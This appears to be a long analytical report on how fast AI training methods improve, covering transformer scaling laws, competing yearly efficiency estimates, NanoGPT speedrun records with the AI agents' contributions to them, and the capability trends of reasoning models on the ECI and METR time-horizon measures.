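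At this small scale, the full modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total gain to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To find it, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

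C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39

The transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. The newer components hardly affected this growth rate, since a transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089.

The other advance that depended on scale was a correction to earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published a formula that, for ten times the compute, gives a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, following the 2020 advice wasted almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, but used 3.7 times as much as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP,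 their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

They then extended the fitted curves to that 2023 scale. Because the multipliers are multiplied together, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Advance | Compute multiplier in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
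| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two advances thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is well below 22,000, but it covers eleven years and the 22,000 covers nine, so the yearly rates are easier to compare. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of a factor of 2.1 a year, and Ho and colleagues found 2.8. Better data, better tokenizers and inventions that nobody tested could explain the difference.

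The total is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure extrapolates from them to runs about 100,000 times larger. The total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and 35,860 if it were a quarter larger. Over eleven years, those totals still amount to only 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

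Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their formula, in which the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the formula would attribute much of that growth to general progress over time.

### How a growing budget can look like a stream of inventions

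Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the old one's compute at 10^19 FLOP, and its advantage doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. Two companies adopt it in year 0 and never change their methods again. One makes its training runs ten times larger every two years, and the other does so every year.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower company's compute (FLOP) | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
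| Its multiplier over the old method | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Faster company's compute (FLOP) | 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Its multiplier over the old method | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

The slower company's methods improve by 41% a year when measured against the old method, and the faster company's by 100%, although neither company has had a new idea since year 0. If the slower company started growing its runs at the faster rate in year 4, its methods' rate of improvement would appear to rise sharply.

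Measured progress can be fast or zero depending on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout, so by that measure they make no progress.

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues had been misled in this way, because their data after 2018 include both large and small models from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should in principle have found no progress. This is a reasonable point, but the commenter also noted that date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

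Scale-dependent advances are also hard to recognize in small experiments. Byrnes suggests this is partly why nobody corrected the 2020 recipe until 2022. The error had mattered little before then, and finding it took many expensive runs.

### What the faster estimates measure

Later estimates are often much higher than 3 times a year, mostly because they measure something else. Ho lists several in a review for Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, measured capability by combining many benchmarks instead of using the loss. The fastest pretraining estimate in the review measures how quickly the least compute used fell among models that reached the same benchmark score. The table adds the small training runs by Patel and Han described earlier.

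| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, using public methods and data in small runs | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, counting only known inventions | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score, without distilled models | 6 | 2–50 |
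| Fastest estimate in the Epoch AI review | Least compute to match a benchmark score, with distilled models | 16 | 2–200 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The first covers only one standard deviation of measured noise, the second covers only the uncertainty about the exponents, and the last is the range its author gave for an overall guess of 20 times a year.

The largest difference is between catching up and advancing the frontier. A catch-up estimate measures how much compute someone needs to match an existing model. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes this much easier. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain if we count only the small model, but training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone. Distillation can't by itself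 produce a model better than the best teacher.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows how much catch-up and frontier rates of efficiency improvement can differ. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period. Improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The frontier rate is the one that matters for a sudden jump in the best models, and it is probably well below the catch-up rates.

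The same paper found that the compute developers needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61. This counts against the assumption in Ho's original model that everyone has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill had already objected to this assumption, and in the review, Ho accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower as a result. Whitfill and two colleagues later also estimated progress at a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 40.

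Matching individual models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The more likely explanation is that Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed.

### Whether better data did most of the work

Ho's own best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But according to the review, this figure is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate efficiency would have grown about a million-fold between them. DeepSeek-V3 has mixture of experts and newer forms of attention, but these changes don't seem large enough to explain a million-fold improvement.

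Ho thinks much of the missing gain came from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now train on heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. They spend billions of dollars on this data. Unlike scale-dependent methods, better data could also explain why capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute hardly grew. Ho isn't fully convinced, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress.

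Patel and Han provide the most direct evidence. They compared the 2019 GPT-2 recipe with the 2025 OLMo-2 recipe, and a dataset of web pages linked from Reddit with a much larger and more carefully filtered one. Better data produced about three times the gain that better models did. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which was 44-fold.

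These results may overstate the importance of data for large models. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page hurts its performance, whereas a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. Patel and Han also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible without instability or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to show that benefit.

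The explanation also depends on how progress is measured. Byrnes argues that better training data raises benchmark scores a lot but barely changes a model's loss on a fixed text. If so, data can explain much of the fast progress on benchmarks but little of the gain of 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues measured from loss, and scale-dependent methods are a better candidate for explaining that gain. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of data, so their study doesn't settle the question.

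### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the three estimates Byrnes collected, of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, agree by accident. One is the loss-based figure from Ho and colleagues, which Byrnes attributes mostly to the growing advantage of the transformer and the corrected recipe. Another concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, where distillation makes a large difference.

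The remaining estimate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that methods now improve about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them cuts the share of their computing power it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who had already counted the extra chips at full value would count the same gain twice by adding that improvement.

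Apart from the transformer and the corrected recipe, Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes gains from better data, longer inputs and more efficient use of particular chips. As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from data, 5 from the learning algorithm and 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that this account is possible.

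One commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques came after the study period, which ends in mid-2023. By then Byrnes had raised the estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 times to 10 times, partly in response to such comments. Another reader thought that experiments this small could seriously underestimate the gains. Byrnes conceded only that minor inaccuracies were likely. The objection seems stronger than that, because the extrapolation depends heavily on two exponents.

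The commenter who listed the techniques pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one benchmark using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw no published method that explained this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much book text. Either an unpublished method or better training data could explain the result, and outsiders often can't tell which was responsible.

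### A normal year

For pretraining loss, a normal year's gain was probably a factor of 2 to 4. The statistical study and the reconstruction from known inventions both give rates in this range, although they share some assumptions and neither rules out a factor as low as 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of a similar pace in image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. For matching an existing model's benchmark scores, a yearly gain of a factor of 10 or more seems ordinary.

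The inventions came unevenly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one new design and one corrected recipe produced most of the gains, which look smooth mainly because compute grew smoothly. But their study stops in 2023, and nobody outside the companies has a year-by-year record of any one company's methods, so a smooth industry average could hide large jumps at individual companies.

Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, says companies often find small improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes find one of about 2 times, and "every once in a while" find one of about 10 times. This gives a rough idea of how such a jump could happen. Six small improvements make an ordinary threefold year. A tenfold year could come from a single rare improvement or from about thirteen small ones, probably more, since combined gains tend to fall short of their product.

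## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress on one fixed training task

Training methods rarely get as direct a test as solvers do. The closest equivalent is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text called FineWeb, and their model must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-back text, a perplexity of about 27. They may change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must show that they didn't reach the target by luck. Each record comes with a description of what changed, and nearly all come with public code or logs.

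The first entry, from May 2024, took 45 minutes to reproduce the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. By late January 2025, another 20 records had cut the time to 2.9 minutes. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the first entry. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first entry. By METR's numbering, this would be record 93.

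### What made training faster

| Record | Date | Main change | Time before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 minutes | 21% |
| 5 | October 2024 | Newer architecture | 22.3 → 15.2 minutes | 32% |
| 12 | November 2024 | Faster attention code | 7.2 → 5.0 minutes | 30% |
| 13 | November 2024 | Schedule for attention | 5.0 → 4.7 minutes | 7% |
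| 93 | October 2026 | N-gram hints | 39.9 → 6.7 seconds | 83% |

An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change the model's weights after each batch of text. Most of the weights sit in large matrices, and the suggested change to a matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weak ones. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon applies this formula five times to the strength s of every direction:

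s → 3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

Strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, for example, both become about 0.7. Muon can do this for a whole matrix using only matrix multiplications, which the chips perform quickly. Jordan reports that Muon adds less than 2% to the training time and makes each token about 1.5 times as useful.

Record 5 combined several changes to the model. One rescales the vectors that attention compares, which keeps the comparison scores within a sensible range. Another replaces the activation function with one that sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. Some layers also contribute nothing at the start of training, and the vocabulary table has a few unused rows so that the chip can process it more efficiently.

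Record 12 came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch software library. Attention compares each token with earlier ones, but many of these comparisons help little. FlexAttention lets a programmer specify which ones to skip, then generates efficient code for the rest. METR points out that the library is sophisticated, but the contestant mainly had to switch to it. Record 13, set five days later, added a schedule that limits attention to a short distance back early in training and extends it later. This reduces the computation in the early steps, when the model can't yet make much use of distant text.

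The October 2026 record relies on a lookup table. Brunborg built it using the machine's CPUs, which earlier contestants had left mostly idle. The table records which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The contest's test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only one to five times in the training text. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. However, most of the overall gain comes from stock phrases and other ordinary text.

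### Which gains carry over to large models

Muon is the clearest case of a gain that carried over beyond the contest. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, adopted it. In October 2024, Jordan also tested the contest's methods together by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense sentence completion. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction. Cost therefore fell 2.5-fold, when the contest's record was about 3.5 times faster than its first entry. A good part of the early gain thus remained at twelve times the model size, though frontier models are far larger. Jordan expects some methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores.

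The October 2025 post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ranks 16 later changes by how widely they might apply. The top-ranked machine-learning change starts each training sample at the beginning of a document and limits its length, since one long document could otherwise supply a quarter of the text in a training step. This change saved about 3 seconds and doesn't depend on the type of chip. The lowest-ranked engineering change reduced the number of certain adjustable values from 64 to 56, which saved about 1.5 seconds, probably because of how the chip reads its memory. The ten machine-learning changes saved about 19 of the 28 seconds, and the engineering changes saved the rest.

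Training time also falls when the same chips do more calculations per second, which improves speed but not compute efficiency. METR cites an estimate that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware became about 700 times faster between 2019 and early 2026. The same analysis and a second one estimate that compute efficiency improved by only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or roughly 30 to 40 times over the whole period. Patel and Han found a similar rate, 1.57 times a year, in their small training runs.

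The n-gram hints will probably help large models much less. A small model trained for a few seconds has almost no chance to memorize a rare passage, so a lookup table helps it a great deal. A frontier model has far more parameters and is trained on far more text, so it can memorize more of these passages without the table. The hints might still save a large model from using its parameters to store rare phrases, but nobody can infer the size of that benefit from a contest on web text.

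### Whether the easy gains ran out

On a log-log plot of training time against record number, a fit made before the latest records had a slope of −0.80 up to about record 12 and −0.53 after it. Doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43% at the first slope and by 31% at the second. At either slope, each new record saves a smaller percentage than the one before. Record 51, for example, would save 1.6% at the steeper slope and 1.0% at the shallower one.

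Contestants seem to have used up the easy improvements early, and that rapid early progress was largely catching up with existing research. The first entry reproduced a 2019 model, which contestants could improve with techniques that other researchers had already published. METR classified only one of the first 20 records, Muon, as an invention of the contest. Over all 77 records, imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Like CPLEX in 1998, the contest started with a backlog of existing techniques, though contestants worked through it over a series of records.

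The later records don't fit the shallow line well either. The table combines the times that Jordan and Brunborg list. (Contestants re-timed record 21 under new rules and with newer software, which is why the third row starts higher than the second one ends.)

| Records | Reached by | Time in seconds | Average reduction per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | November 2024 | 2,700 → 302 | 18% |
| 13–21 | January 2025 | 302 → 176 | 6% |
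| 22–40 | October 2025 | 181 → 142 | 1.3% |
| 41–77 | March 2026 | 142 → 86 | 1.3% |
| 78–91 | October 2026 | 86 → 68 | 1.7% |
| 92 | October 2026 | 68 → 40 | 41% |
| 93 | October 2026 | 40 → 6.7 | 83% |

The average gain fell quickly over the first 21 records and then stopped falling. If it had followed the shallow line, it would have shrunk from about 1.8% around record 30 to 0.6% around record 85. If the line had continued from record 77, contestants would have needed about 9,500 records to reach 6.7 seconds.

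Small gains can therefore add up to steady progress, at least for a while. Between records 21 and 91, training became 2.7 times faster, although no single record saved more than about 8%. If each record saves 1.3%, 53 records halve the training time. But this doesn't show that improvements stayed equally easy to find. Contestants decide how many changes to put into one record (record 92 combined at least six), and nobody counts failed attempts, so the table would look the same even if each success took more and more of them.

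The record stayed near three minutes from January until July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, though some observers had thought the contest was saturated. The contributor responsible for most of those improvements didn't work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for about six months. In a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contributor called the changes "pretty surface level". Easy improvements were evidently still available while progress was flat, so a shortage of people looking for them explains the pause better than a lack of ideas does.

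The two largest percentage gains came last, whereas gains should have shrunk over time if contestants had simply found the easiest improvements first. Both records used large n-gram tables, and Brunborg also used idle processors and about fifty times as much training text as the early 2025 version. The contest had always provided those processors, so the jump didn't need a bigger budget. But it relied on a part of the task that earlier contestants had mostly ignored, so it is weak evidence of how much more they could have gained by refining the neural network alone.

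### People and AI agents

To see what kinds of ideas people and AI agents contribute, METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help classify each record by how original its idea was. Changes METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold in total. Because the gains multiply, the deeper ideas account for a factor of only about 1.5. These deeper ideas appeared both early and late. Record 62, for instance, introduced a table of learned values for pairs of neighbouring tokens and saved 5%.

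Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Each record saved between 0.5% and 1.3%, and together they saved about 4%. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but they were similar to recent human contributions. Four cases are too few for a firm comparison, especially since nobody has published how much computing power the agents used or how much guidance people gave them.

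In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds. By August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) had counted five AI-credited contributions to the contest and judged their share of total progress fairly small. It found no clear acceleration, although some contestants may have used AI without saying so. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system had cut the record by about 23%, which METR did not consider outstanding by that contest's historical standards. Both assessments came before Brunborg's record.

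Agents have improved at this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 of the contest's early improvements, and they recovered less than half of the human speed-up. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the contest's separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The project took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

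The human record then moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, reports 153 attempts on the same track by 18 models working without human help. Some attempts lasted more than a week. The best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is 2,726 steps, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600.

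These attempts measure diminishing returns more directly than the list of records does, because they show how long each agent worked. Fable 5 made about half of its eventual improvement in the first 24 hours, reaching 3,010 steps, and the other half took more than seven days.

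## Reasoning models in 2024: a new training method and a faster trend

The speedrun's contestants were refining an old task, whereas the AI industry sped up in 2024 mainly by adding a new stage of training. OpenAI had progressed from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by scaling up pretraining a million-fold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The company then scaled up pretraining only once more, about tenfold, for GPT-4.5, and soon retired that model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models.

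### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, each time writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A program marks each answer right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

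In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same problem. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 (before some rescaling). If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time, so it could not have replaced pretraining.

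Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. If checking its own arithmetic leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often. But the model gets only one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining does for the same compute.

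### Why the early gains were cheap

Despite this inefficiency, the first gains took little compute, because companies had previously put so little into the method. By Ord's rough estimate, reasoning training added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. The table shows how much compute it takes to make reasoning training ten times larger, assuming pretraining stays the same size.

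| Reasoning training compared with pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% |
| Equal | 5.5 times |
| 10 times as large | 9.2 times |

A company could thus increase the compute it uses for reasoning training a hundredfold, from 1% of its pretraining compute to 100%, while only doubling its total training compute. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50.

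Automatic checking also kept costs down, since developers didn't need people to grade each attempt. The trained models could make good use of far more computing power when answering. In one early example that Ord analysed, training let the model use a chain of thought about 30 times as long, and most of the improvement came from this extra thinking. Unlike training, which the company pays for once, the longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

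### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Measuring the effect on overall progress requires a scale that covers both old and new models. Most benchmarks don't last long enough, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind the ECI, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

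C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard. The values of C, D and α are the ones that best fit all the known scores together. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through a third model that was tested on both benchmarks. In an example where both benchmarks have an α of 0.1, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73% on the older one, which puts B 10 points above A. On the newer one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 10 points above B and therefore 20 points above A. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A gain of 10 points corresponds to a METR time horizon nearly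 five times as long, according to a conversion in the same paper.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth. But the ECI combines different tests, which could create a false change in the trend's slope if the newer tests happened to suit newer models. A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

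### Testing for a faster trend

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. For each measure, it compared eight curves. One was a straight line, one consisted of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one could bend at a single date. The other five curved upwards at different rates, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

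To avoid favouring the more flexible curves, the researchers tested each one on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the early models, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The test isn't entirely free of hindsight, because Epoch chose to separate reasoning models after seeing how well they had done. A single straight line predicted best for WeirdML, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from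 before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

Epoch AI later updated the ECI trends using data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best other models. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. If both lines continued to November 2026, they would be more than 21 points apart, and far more of that gap would come from the faster rate than from the initial jump.

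Some of the acceleration seems to have begun before o1, although the early scores are uncertain by several points. Among models that Epoch doesn't count as reasoning models, the record barely rose in the first year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. It rose about 11 points in the second year, reaching 134.3 by October 2024 and 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch notes that companies were using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for answers at about the same time, so it cannot credit the whole change to one method.

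### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, which does not depend on joining benchmarks, also shows faster progress. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by timing them. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times for an older and a newer set of tasks:

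| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row uses old estimates for the earliest models in both columns.) Progress is faster in later periods with either set of tasks, but the new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

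A related weakness is that METR treats its figures for human working time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these figures and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easy range between GPT-4o in May 2024, with a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with an hour. The uneven scale could explain part of the 2024 acceleration, but it can't explain the growth that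 followed. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 719 minutes, so the horizon had kept doubling about every three months above the easy range.

Most of the acceleration seems to have come from better use of longer thinking. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without chain of thought. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but the large difference in growth rates fits Ord's analysis.

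### Faster at mathematics and programming

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks. Companies have deliberately improved their models in these areas, and reasoning training works best there because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration could therefore reflect the new method's gains in these areas, while progress on other tasks continued at its old pace.

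There is plenty of evidence that models are worse at tasks without clear answers. In November 2026, METR tested models on tasks that require judgment, including designing new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

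These results show how good the models are, but a model that is poor at a task can still be improving quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence about speed. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies, and found that time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, at 80% reliability. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the estimates implied. Four months is a short period, but this suggests that the acceleration was weaker in ordinary work than on benchmarks.

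### The slowdown that people expected

The compute used for a new training method can grow much faster than a company's total training compute, but only while it is a small share of that total. If each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds the same number of points to an index, a 100-fold increase each year adds twice that number annually. Once reasoning training takes up most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If the total grows fourfold a year, the annual gain falls to 0.6 times the points from a tenfold increase, a drop of 70%. Over a decade, this would look like a one-time jump spread over a few years, but during those years it would look like a steeper trend.

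In October 2025 Ord argued that this point was near. xAI had indicated that it used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, and Ord thought other companies were not far behind. Ord also expected poor returns from further scaling, based on two charts OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Others predicted that METR's doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

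Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but considers the evidence thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes. Better algorithms can also change the returns to additional compute. In one experiment, much smaller than o1's training, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it was still a small part of the total cost.

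The cost of longer thinking has also fallen quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months.

The expected slowdown had not appeared in the main measures by late 2026. In Epoch's data, the ECI record rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the level the trend reaches in late September. The Epoch Brief of November 2026 reports 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 6 points above the trend and at the top of Epoch's 90% prediction range. Epoch recalculates the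 scale as new results come in, so the true lead over the trend may be a few points smaller.

Time horizons also grew faster than expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer tasks and still found exponential growth, according to Newsroom America. In December, METR said both the ECI and its own capability index were still on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

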